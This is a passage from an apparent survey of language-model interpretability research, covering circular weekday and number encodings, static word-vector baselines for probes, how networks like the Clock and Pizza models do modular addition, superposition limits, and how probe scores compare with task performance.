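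The test case was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving a pair of chords up or down in pitch, or inverting them, leaves their association roughly the same. An exactly symmetric table of associations accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the real one. The theory predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, each in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The vectors matched this prediction almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The same arrangement appeared in ChordBERT, a transformer with only 4.7 million parameters, with a similarity of 0.91.

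Their third case concerns stars and constellations, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found arranged on a sphere in several large language models. Storan and colleagues recovered a rougher sphere from the word counts of four stargazing guides totaling about 131,000 words. Its similarity to the true positions averaged 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. They had chosen the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts already correlated with positions in the sky, so the result shows only that some texts contain the sphere. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such correlation.

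Storan and colleagues point out that most families of words probably have no symmetry of this kind. Their proofs, like those of Karkada and colleagues, apply to word vectors. They observed that the activations of particular large language models follow the same rule, but did not derive this.

### How much of a "world model" static vectors contain

Researchers have used probes to argue that language models contain more than word statistics. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events. They took the probes' success as evidence that the models had learned something like a map and a timeline.

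Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static vectors in place of activations. He used data that Gurnee and Tegmark had released on about 39,600 places and 37,500 historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and fitted the same kind of linear probe. He then ran two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, on the same names. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

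| | Coordinates of places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors, averaged over the name | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Averages of word vectors therefore get well over half of the way to Llama-2-7B's score. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were similar to those of places in particular parts of the world. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were associated with places further east, and the names of American universities with places further west. A linear probe can combine many such associations into a rough estimate of longitude, even though none of these words specifies a longitude.

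The language models still do much better. Averaging a model's input embeddings over a name gave scores of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as the static vectors, so most of the improvement comes from the layers. Barenholtz attributes the improvement mainly to better sorting into broad groups. Predicting every place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96. Once he subtracted the country averages, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated with the true latitudes at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. No representation put people from the same century in a meaningful order. He argues that richer word associations would also improve this sorting, because places in a country share a language, institutions and neighbours.

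Part of the gap comes from knowing who or what a name refers to. An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tested vectors that an existing method had computed for individual Wikipedia articles, each about one place or person. These vectors scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Pythia-2.8B scored about 0.79 for coordinates and Llama-2-7B scored 0.82 for year of death.

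Predictions with equal scores can still differ in precision. Half of Pythia's predictions for places fell within about 1,190 kilometres of the true location, while half of those from the article vectors fell within about 2,450 kilometres. The comparison also favours the article vectors in one respect, because each vector is already matched to the correct entity, which a language model has to identify from the name.

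One of Barenholtz's checks also suggests that the models hold more fine detail than his main analysis implies. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a country label could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest. Within countries, its predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55, up from 0.35. After he also removed what GloVe vectors could predict, the correlation was still 0.46. A probe fitted to the whole world probably gives most of its weight to distinguishing countries and so misses some of the detail within them. GloVe's word associations mostly do not account for this detail, though richer ones might.

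A map should also work for regions that weren't used to fit the probe, but every representation failed this test. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, the predictions for its places were worse than guessing the average location. For omitted periods of history, predictions from the two language models were slightly better than guessing the average (R² of 0.11 and 0.19), and those from the static vectors were worse.

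Barenholtz applied the same comparison to claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of 25 language models that distinguishes sentences about painful situations from matched controls, such as sentences about fear. Static vectors ranked a painful sentence above a control 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for the language models and 73 per cent for a count of keywords. The static vectors' score fell to 66 to 71 per cent against sentences about intense positive experiences. The language models separated pain from those in every case.

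For emotions, he followed Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used stories that never name the emotion the character feels. Those stories are not public, so he used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated from the same instructions. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. Stories that avoid the word "desperate" can still contain the arrests, lost jobs and broken marriages that tend to appear near it. The result shows that word associations are enough to pass the test, but it is not a direct comparison with Claude because the stories differ from the originals.

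Barenholtz argues that decoding alone can't show that language models have models of the world, though he doesn't conclude that they lack them. He says researchers should report static vectors as a baseline alongside their probes. This baseline is more demanding than the random embeddings described earlier because it measures how much of a probe's success comes from word associations. His comparisons don't cover experiments that change a model's activations and observe its behaviour, which static vectors can't reproduce.

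### Periodic patterns that a probe cannot read

The embeddings of numbers can look orderly by one measure and fail another. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in models that have a single token for each. They put the embeddings in numerical order and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly their values rise and fall at each period. For example, if the embeddings of numbers ending in the same digit have something in common, the result has a spike at period 10.

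Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system examined, including GPT-2, several Llama models, language models that are not transformers, and static word vectors. They appeared even when each number was represented only by how often it occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

It is tempting to infer from a spike at period 10 that the model encodes the last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by T. They report the results as Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100:

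κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

A κ of 85 for the last digit, for instance, corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5 per cent.

They trained three kinds of model on the same set of about 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a transformer with 320 million parameters. The other two were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time while updating an internal state. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design, had 318 million parameters, and the LSTM, a much older one, had 232 million.

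| | κ for odd or even | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM's embeddings had a periodic structure, with a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe could not read the last digit (the remainder mod 10) from them at all.

Besides having a different design, the LSTM was smaller than the other two models, and Fu and colleagues trained it with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. When they used that optimiser for the other two models, κ for the last digit was still 72 and 70. An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's κ to 85 for odd or even and 39 for the last digit. The design therefore seems to account for most of the difference.

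### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for a remainder to be readable but not sufficient. A small example makes the reason clear. Give each number n a one-dimensional embedding

e(n) = A(n mod 2) + B⌊n/2⌋,

where n mod 2 is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. The constant A sets how far apart odd and even numbers are, and B sets how quickly the embedding grows with the size of the number. With A = 1 and the numbers 0 to 3, two choices of B give:

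| | e(0) | e(1) | e(2) | e(3) | Average of evens | Average of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| B = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The averages for odd and even numbers are 1 apart in both cases, so the Fourier power at period 2, which depends only on that gap, is also the same. With B = 0.1, a threshold at 0.5 separates odd from even numbers perfectly. With B = 2, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so no threshold separates them. The best threshold classifies three of the four numbers correctly, but only because the list is so short. For 1,000 numbers arranged this way, the best possible accuracy is 50.1 per cent.

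The first part of the theorem states that if there is no Fourier power at period T or its harmonics, the averages for all the remainders are the same. A fitted logistic probe, like the one Fu and colleagues used, then does no better than chance. The second part generalises the example by stating that for any period, however large the spike, there are embeddings from which no linear classifier can read the remainder more than slightly better than chance.

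A spike measures how far apart the group averages are, but a probe can separate the groups only if the members of each group also stay close to their average in at least one direction. In the LSTM's embeddings, the group averages are well separated, but the numbers within each group vary so much in the same directions that the groups overlap.

Fu and colleagues leave open whether weekday and month circles can hide the same problem. A circle drawn through seven average positions would have the same weakness as a spike, since it leaves out the scatter around each average. Gupta and colleagues measured this scatter in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it mostly moves all seven days together, which suggests that the problem is mild in that model. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement in GPT-2.

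### What makes remainders readable

To find out which features of the text matter, Fu and colleagues altered the transformer's training data. Some changes shortened the stretch of text the model could process at once. Others limited how many numbers could appear in the same stretch, or replaced the numbers in a text with a sequence of numbers from elsewhere, so that they no longer fitted the surrounding words. The most drastic change replaced each number with a random one, keeping only the numbers' overall frequencies.

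| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view | 77.2 |
| 64 tokens in view | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | 53.0 |
| 8 tokens in view | 51.7 |
| Only 1 number in view | 45.0 |
| 2 tokens in view | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other texts | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the original frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes stayed almost the same in every row, including the last. They depend only on how often each number occurs. Readable remainders depend on how numbers occur with words and with each other, and they get weaker as the researchers remove more of this information. A model can learn this information without being asked for a sum, although the text may contain sums.

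Static vectors trained on the same text reached a κ of 27 to 29 for the last digit, while the transformer reached 45 even when it could see only one number at a time. Both learned from word statistics, but the transformer extracted more from the text, so the learning method also affects how clean the encoding is.

Small published models do very well on this test. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has a κ of 99.4 for odd or even and 99.9 for the last digit. Its embeddings separate the ten last digits almost perfectly, even though the complete model is bad at naming the next number, as described earlier. The remainder after division by 7 has no special role in decimal notation, and κ for it is at chance in GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B. However, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reaches 84.

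Training on arithmetic can also produce readable remainders. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokeniser split them into groups of three digits, and the models developed near-perfect κ values for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each token of the answer is then the sum of two groups and a possible carry, modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000.

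When every number and every sum fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around. The κ values stayed near chance, and the periodic patterns varied from run to run. One of these runs still learned to add pairs it had not seen in training. Readable remainders are not sufficient for addition, and this run shows that they are not always necessary either.

### What a statistical origin leaves open

Language models may still use the structure they get from word statistics. Karkada and colleagues think the geometry is important because models use it, and they cite experiments on larger models, including some in which moving the day's encoding along the circle changed the answer. The origin of a structure doesn't determine what a model does with it. Models tend to learn simple statistics early in training, so later layers could learn to use the circle where doing so helps.

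The experiments on numbers make it even harder to infer how a model uses an encoding from how the encoding arose. Training on ordinary text and training on nine-digit addition both produced embeddings from which a number's last digit could be read. Someone who examined only the embeddings could not tell which training had produced them, or whether the rest of the model could add.

One experiment by Fu and colleagues bears on whether such structure is useful. They took the transformer trained on unaltered text and the one trained on random numbers, and trained both further on additions with six and nine digits. The first learned considerably faster. This fits the idea that readable remainders give a model a head start, but the second model also lacked everything else that text conveys about numbers, such as which are larger. Isolating the effect of the geometry would require removing it from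 a model while leaving the model's other knowledge of numbers intact.

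## What modular addition needs beyond a circular encoding

If Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle and each later day is another 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees around, then Friday, four days later, is at 205.7 degrees. Moving forward three days means turning another 3 × 360/7 ≈ 154.3 degrees. The sum is 205.7 + 154.3 = 360 degrees, the same direction as 0, so three days after Friday is Monday.

A language model stores each of these angles as a cosine and a sine, mixed into a much longer vector, rather than as a single number. Adding two vectors is the easiest way for a transformer to combine them, but it gives the wrong answer here. Suppose the model encodes "three" on the same circle, at 154.3 degrees. Friday is then at (−0.90, −0.43) and "three" is at (−0.90, 0.43). Their sum, (−1.80, 0), points to 180 degrees, which is halfway between Thursday and Friday.

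### Why the two inputs must interact

To get from two points on a circle to the point at the sum of their angles, one needs the angle-addition identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

If a is the day's angle on the circle and b is the number's, their sum has the coordinates cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b. With Monday at angle 0, Friday and "three" give 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 for the cosine and 0.39 − 0.39 = 0 for the sine, and the point (1, 0) is Monday. Every term on the right side of these formulas multiplies a coordinate of the day by a coordinate of the number, and no weighted sum of the four coordinates can replace these products.

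Rearranging the days wouldn't help. Number the days from 0 to 6 and the offsets from 0 to 6 as well, counting seven days as zero. Suppose that for starting day a and offset b, the model gives each possible answer c the score

f_c(a) + g_c(b),

where f_c and g_c can be any functions at all. Apart from rescaling steps, a transformer is limited to scores of this kind if its attention weights are fixed and it has no MLPs. Its final vector is then one part that depends on the day plus another that depends on the number, and the readout is linear.

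If the model is always right, the correct answer must always score higher than the day after it:

f_{a+b}(a) + g_{a+b}(b) > f_{a+b+1}(a) + g_{a+b+1}(b),

where the subscripts wrap around at 7. Now add up these inequalities for all 49 pairs. On the left, collect the terms for one answer c. Each starting day leads to c with exactly one offset, so the sum contains f_c once for every day and g_c once for every offset. On the right, c appears whenever a + b is one less than c. That also happens with exactly one offset for each day, so the same 14 terms appear. The two totals are therefore equal, although the left one has to be larger. This contradiction shows that no choice of f and g solves the task.

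The proof depends on the wrap-around. Ordinary addition doesn't need an interaction between a and b, because the score 2ca + 2cb − c² is highest when c = a + b. This score equals (a + b)² − (c − a − b)², and the first term is the same for every answer c, so it doesn't affect their order.

A model with no interaction between the two inputs can also solve most of the weekday problems. It can assign the answers consecutive values, from 3 for Thursday to 9 for Wednesday, and choose the one whose value is closest to a + b. This rule uses an additive score and is right whenever a + b is between 3 and 9, which covers 37 of the 49 pairs. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B got only 31 and 29 right, so their weekday results alone do not prove that they use an interaction. Their month results are stronger evidence, because they got 125 and 143 of the 144 problems right, while the same rule gets 108. The regression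 on Mistral 7B described earlier gives more direct evidence, since the day and the number, treated separately, did not fully explain its late activations.

### Four steps, and where the circle helps

To answer "Three days from Friday is", a model has to do the following:

1. Attention must bring the day and the number to the same position.
2. Attention or an MLP must combine them in a way that isn't just addition.
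3. The result must wrap around, so that totals of 3 and 10 both lead to Thursday.
4. The readout must give the resulting day the highest score.

Attention can supply the interaction between the two inputs because a head multiplies the information it copies from one token by a weight that can depend on another token. An MLP can supply it because it applies a nonlinear function to a sum of both inputs.

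A circular encoding of the days helps mainly with the wrap-around, since a full turn leads back to the same point. The model must still bring the inputs together, multiply them, and convert the number into an angle, with each unit equal to a seventh of a turn. As described earlier, a linear probe can't read remainders after division by 7 from GPT-2's embeddings of the numbers up to 999. For just the seven words from "one" to "seven", some matrix could almost certainly produce the right angles, but the model would have to learn it.

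A circular encoding lets one rule, rotation, cover every pair of a day and a number. A model that learns this rule can add pairs it never saw in training, whereas a model that memorises the sums has to see each one.

### Clock and Pizza

Very small networks can learn all four steps if they train on nothing else. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It has 128-dimensional vectors, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons, which implies about 227,000 parameters, around one five-hundredth of GPT-2's 124 million.

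They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This late generalisation is called grokking. Most of the network's general method for adding had already formed before the rise, but accuracy jumped only as the training procedure, which penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers.

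Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The embedding places each number a on several circles at once, with coordinates cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for different frequencies w_k = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers compute cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), and the output weights turn these into scores for every answer c:

score(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

Each cosine is largest when c is the right answer. But with 113 numbers on one circle, the next number gets a cosine of 0.998, so a small error could rank it above the right answer. The network therefore uses five frequencies, each with its own circle. Neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer has a high cosine on all five. A single circle would be enough for the seven weekdays, because the cosine for a neighbouring day is only 0.62.

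The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others improved performance slightly.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention weights fixed at the same value for every token, so that attention could only add the two embeddings.

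The Pizza algorithm starts from that simple sum, which seemed to fail in the weekday example. For every pair whose answer is Monday, the second coordinate of the sum is zero.

| Offset | Starting day | First coordinate of the vector sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday | 2.00 |
| 1 | Sunday | 1.25 |
| 2 | Saturday | −0.45 |
| 3 | Friday | −1.80 |
| 4 | Thursday | −1.80 |
| 5 | Wednesday | −0.45 |
| 6 | Tuesday | 1.25 |

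All seven sums lie on one straight line through the centre of the circle. The sums for Tuesday lie on another line, turned by 25.7 degrees, and each of the other days has its own line too. The lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza's, and a network can find the answer by identifying which line the sum is on.

The direction of the sum is half the angle we want, or exactly opposite to it. Doubling the direction fixes both problems, because two opposite directions become the same when doubled. An MLP can do this with absolute values, thanks to the approximation

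|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Absolute values are easy for an MLP, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. When the model calculates two days after Saturday, the factor is only 0.22. The right day still has the highest score, but by a smaller margin, so noise can more easily change the answer. The problem is severe with 59 numbers. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle in a Pizza network's embedding, the network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent. Like the Clock network, it needs several circles that compensate for one another's weaknesses.

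*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network without attention can do the same. Each of its hidden neurons computes

ReLU(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)),

with its own random shifts φ₁ and φ₂, and contributes to the score of answer c with the weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). Averaged over many neurons, everything cancels except a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)). For any odd prime modulus, such as 7, the chance of a right answer approaches certainty as the number of neurons grows.

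Researchers disagree about whether trained networks use two different methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had compared. With either kind of attention, the inputs to the MLP formed the disc produced by adding two vectors, as they also did in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, understood as attention computing the sum of the angles, "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both methods as versions of one procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a coarse group and the groups together identify it.

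The Clock account is still in use, for instance in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026). Much of the evidence fits either account. Nanda and colleagues found cos(w(a + b)) in the MLP's output, where it would appear whether the multiplication happened in attention or in the MLP. On both accounts, the model needs something beyond the circular encoding to make a and b interact.

These networks also show that a circle can exist without contributing much to addition. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had six circles in its embedding. Using only three of them gave 99.7 per cent accuracy, while using only the other three gave 16.7 per cent and hardly affected the predictions. The researchers suspect that the three weaker circles formed early in training to cover pairs that the main ones handled badly, and then were no longer needed. The embedding in Nanda and colleagues' network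 also contains a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network barely use. Since circles can have almost no function even in networks trained only on modular addition, an unused circle in GPT-2 would not be surprising.

Many networks solve modular addition without a circular encoding. By a strict test of circularity, only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve and could also reach perfect accuracy. Evidence for base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that large language models may also add in another way.

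### Representing many features and computing many

Weekday addition doesn't need any geometry if the model simply stores the table. Give an MLP one neuron for each of the 49 pairs. The neuron for Friday and "three" computes

ReLU(x + y − 1),

where x is 1 if the day is Friday, y is 1 if the number is "three", and both are otherwise 0. Its output is 1 only if both conditions hold, and it raises the score of Monday. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 MLPs, so the table would take up less than 2 per cent of one MLP.

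Each of these neurons computes the logical AND of two features. A language model needs far more of these combinations than it has neurons, so it can't reserve one neuron for each. It can save space through superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions. Adler and Shavit (2024) calculated in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the amount of space saved is very different for storing features and for computing them.

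If only a few of m features are active at a time, on the order of log m neurons are enough to represent them. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which describes how many nearly orthogonal directions fit into a space. Computing m new features, however, takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters.

The lower limit comes from counting. Suppose that a network receives yes-or-no features, two of which are active at a time, and has to output the ANDs of m given pairs in a given order. The same architecture must be able to handle any such list if someone sets its parameters suitably. The m pairs alone can be put in

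m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1

different orders. Each order is a different task and requires different parameter settings, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the network needs on the order of m log m parameters. A fixed number of layers with n neurons each has on the order of n² parameters, so n must be at least on the order of √(m log m).

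For a million features, log₂ m is about 20, √(m log₂ m) is about 4,500, and m log₂ m is about 20 million. These formulas leave out constants, but comparing 20 with 4,500 gives a sense of the gap. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, so the limit is close to the true requirement for this family of tasks. They extended the proof to networks that make errors on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half. If errors are allowed and the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the requirement falls only to a constant multiple of m bits.

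The number of neurons needed to represent a set of features depends on how many features are active together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, considered k active features out of m and required a linear probe to recover each one within a small error. The number of neurons needed then grows almost as fast as k². On the order of k² log m neurons are enough, or k log(m/k) if nonlinear decoding is allowed. The difference matters because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can directly pick out only what is linearly readable. But even with linear probes, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons for a fixed k.

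In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution against applying the limit on computation too broadly. The limit concerns an architecture that must be able to carry out every task in a large family, and a single task can need far fewer neurons. For example, the survey describes a network by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of d features, with the features themselves in superposition. It produces roughly d²/2 outputs with about √d neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's formula would require at least about d neurons for an arbitrary list of that many outputs. The two results are consistent because the network by Hänni and colleagues computes one fixed and very regular collection.

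The limit on neurons also assumes a fixed number of layers and limited precision for each parameter, and the proofs concern yes-or-no features rather than positions on a circle. Shi and colleagues add that anyone applying the result to pruned or distilled models would first have to show that those models meet the assumptions.

Computed features can also appear without training. Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random MLPs make all pairwise ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks as the MLP gets wider. So a probe that finds "Friday and three" in a model's activations may be detecting a by-product of mixing the two inputs, which no later layer uses to produce "Monday".

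### Is GPT-2 too small to add weekdays?

A network can represent far more features than it can compute, so we should expect every language model to contain encodings that few or no computations use. A narrower model also has room for fewer computations. But these limits don't explain why a model lacks any particular computation, and weekday addition is a very small one, so we can't conclude that small models encode weekdays but have no room to add them.

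A table that assigns one of seven answers to each of 49 pairs contains at most 49 × log₂ 7 ≈ 138 bits of information. Nanda and colleagues' network learned a table 260 times as long with far fewer parameters than GPT-2 has. In theory even less is enough. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that a network with just two hidden neurons can add any fixed number of terms exactly, for any modulus p, if the neurons use a sine function instead of ReLU. For the ReLU networks they studied, the necessary number of neurons grows with the number of terms t and is at least

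(t − p)/(p + 2).

For two terms and p = 7, this is negative, so the formula sets no minimum at all.

Nanda and colleagues' network was trained only on modular addition, with prompts that consisted of two numbers and an equals sign. It was trained on about 3,800 sums, some 10,000 times each, before it generalised. By contrast, GPT-2 would have to learn weekday addition from scattered sentences in web text. Learning it would lower the prediction error only in those sentences, and the same weights are needed to predict almost everything else in the text.

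This suggests that a model's size limits how many computations it can hold, while its training text determines which ones are useful enough to learn. On this view, GPT-2 was large enough to hold weekday addition, but learning it would have helped too little on the training text. This is an inference from the theory and from the small networks, and there is little direct evidence for it.

The survey by Shi and colleagues describes an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. When training minimised the squared error, the networks computed half of the functions and dropped the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, they computed all 100 approximately, with each neuron contributing to 10 to 12 of them. So a shortage of neurons can lead a network to leave out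 whole computations, but the training objective affects whether it does. All 100 functions mattered equally in this experiment, so it can't show that networks drop the rarer ones.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both do much better on months than on weekdays, which allows a comparison between the tasks at a fixed model size. The table of month sums is almost three times as long, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the lower weekday scores. More month sums in the training text would explain the difference, but so would something specific to weekdays, such as Llama's bias towards a few day names. Engels and colleagues did not count how often either kind of sum occurs in the training text. Huang and Li mention that language models' performance can depend on how often terms occur rather than on the task's structure, but they cite this from earlier work and do not test it.

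Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 has fewer layers. Nanda and colleagues' network needed only one layer, but it did not have to work out from a sentence which words to add.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could train models of GPT-2's size on web text mixed with different numbers of weekday sums. If accuracy on the sums rose with their number and the models predicted other text equally well, a lack of examples would be the better explanation. If accuracy stayed near chance regardless of the number of sums, the cause would more likely be depth, size or the training procedure.

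## Probe scores compared with task scores

GPT-2 encodes weekdays and numbers in an orderly way but fails at some simple tasks with them. To find out how common such gaps are, researchers have compared a probe's accuracy with the model's own on tasks ranging from English grammar to counting exercise repetitions in videos. The probe often does better. But a probe is itself trained on labelled examples, so how much its higher score reveals about the model depends on how much of its accuracy comes from that training.

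### What else can produce a high probe score

A probe may succeed by learning the labels rather than by finding something the language model has encoded. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. To check a probe for parts of speech, they give each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always have label 4 and "run" label 17. A language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised which label goes with which word.

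A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the task with random labels. If a probe correctly predicts 95 per cent of real parts of speech and 90 per cent of random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95 per cent is weak evidence that the model encodes parts of speech. Linear probes tend to be selective because they have little capacity to memorise labels, which is one reason researchers prefer them.

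Even a selective probe may rely on a different property from the one in its labels. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of words that nearly always belong to one part of speech. A probe can recognise such a word and infer its category, even if the model doesn't encode categories. Shen, Bentum and colleagues instead predict the activations from a list of known features, then remove one feature and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If removing part of speech makes no difference while the word's identity is still on the list, the activations contain no separate trace of part of speech. In the text and speech models they tested, grammatical features and word features each improved the prediction in a way the other did not. Because the method doesn't intervene on the model, it can't show that the model uses either.

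Models also encode properties that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in 2021 with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes recovered verb tense and whether the subject and object were singular or plural, even when these properties didn't help with the task. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In artificial tasks, probes did better than chance even on properties that occurred as random noise in the data. The models used an older architecture than transformers, but transformers can also carry unneeded information.

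In 2024, Samuel Marks reported that linear probes can recover the XOR of apparently unrelated features from a language model's activations. The XOR of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true. A model has no obvious use for many of these combinations, such as the XOR of "this text mentions a weekday" and "this text is a question".

Such an encoding can't come from the two features alone. If a and b are each 0 or 1 and have one axis each, the XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates these pairs of points. But

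a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b),

so a linear probe succeeds as soon as the activations also contain the AND. As described earlier, even a random MLP can make ANDs readable. One plausible explanation is therefore that ordinary mixing in the layers produces XORs as a by-product. A hundred yes-or-no features have 4,950 pairs, and few of their XORs are likely to be useful for anything.

The same by-products could let a probe decode the answers to weekday sums from a model that never computes them. Wednesday is the right answer for exactly seven pairs of a day and a number, so a probe could add up the features for those seven pairs. Testing the probe on pairs left out of its training would reveal this if every pair had its own unrelated feature, but might not if the days and numbers both lie on circles. A layer that mixes them could then supply the products in the angle-addition identities, and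 a probe that has learned to combine those products would also get new pairs right.

### Grammar in 32 models

If a probe measures knowledge that a model uses, models with higher probe scores should generally do better on tasks that need this knowledge. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for English grammar in 32 models, including GPT-2, that ranged from 14 million to 8 billion parameters.

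Their probes try to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", for instance, "guests" is linked to "donate" although four words come between them. The main probe learns a matrix B for which

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two words and dᵢⱼ is the number of links between them in the tree. Joining the words that end up closest together gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of correct links. A variant restricts B to a rotation followed by a rescaling of each coordinate. The remaining probe predicts the word on which each word depends, so it has to get the direction of the link right as well.

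The behavioural test was BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other contains a small error, such as "donates" in place of "donate". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Across the 32 models, none of the three probe scores was a statistically significant predictor of the overall BLiMP score. The best explained about 5 per cent of the variation, after adjustment for sample size. When Agarwal and colleagues looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found significant correlations only for words such as "herself" that must match an earlier noun. For these words, the main probe explained 27 per cent of the variation and its variant explained 36 per cent.

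They also trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words are in a table of static word vectors, which has nothing to do with the sentence's structure. Its score significantly predicted how well models handle irregular word forms. So the score of a probe with no access to grammar can correlate with scores on a grammar test, either by accident or because better models have better activations in general. Either could also explain the result for "herself".

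The comparison of whole models does not rule out a moderate relationship. The adjusted 5 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of this size runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Most models also had similar overall BLiMP accuracies, roughly between 78 and 86 per cent, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

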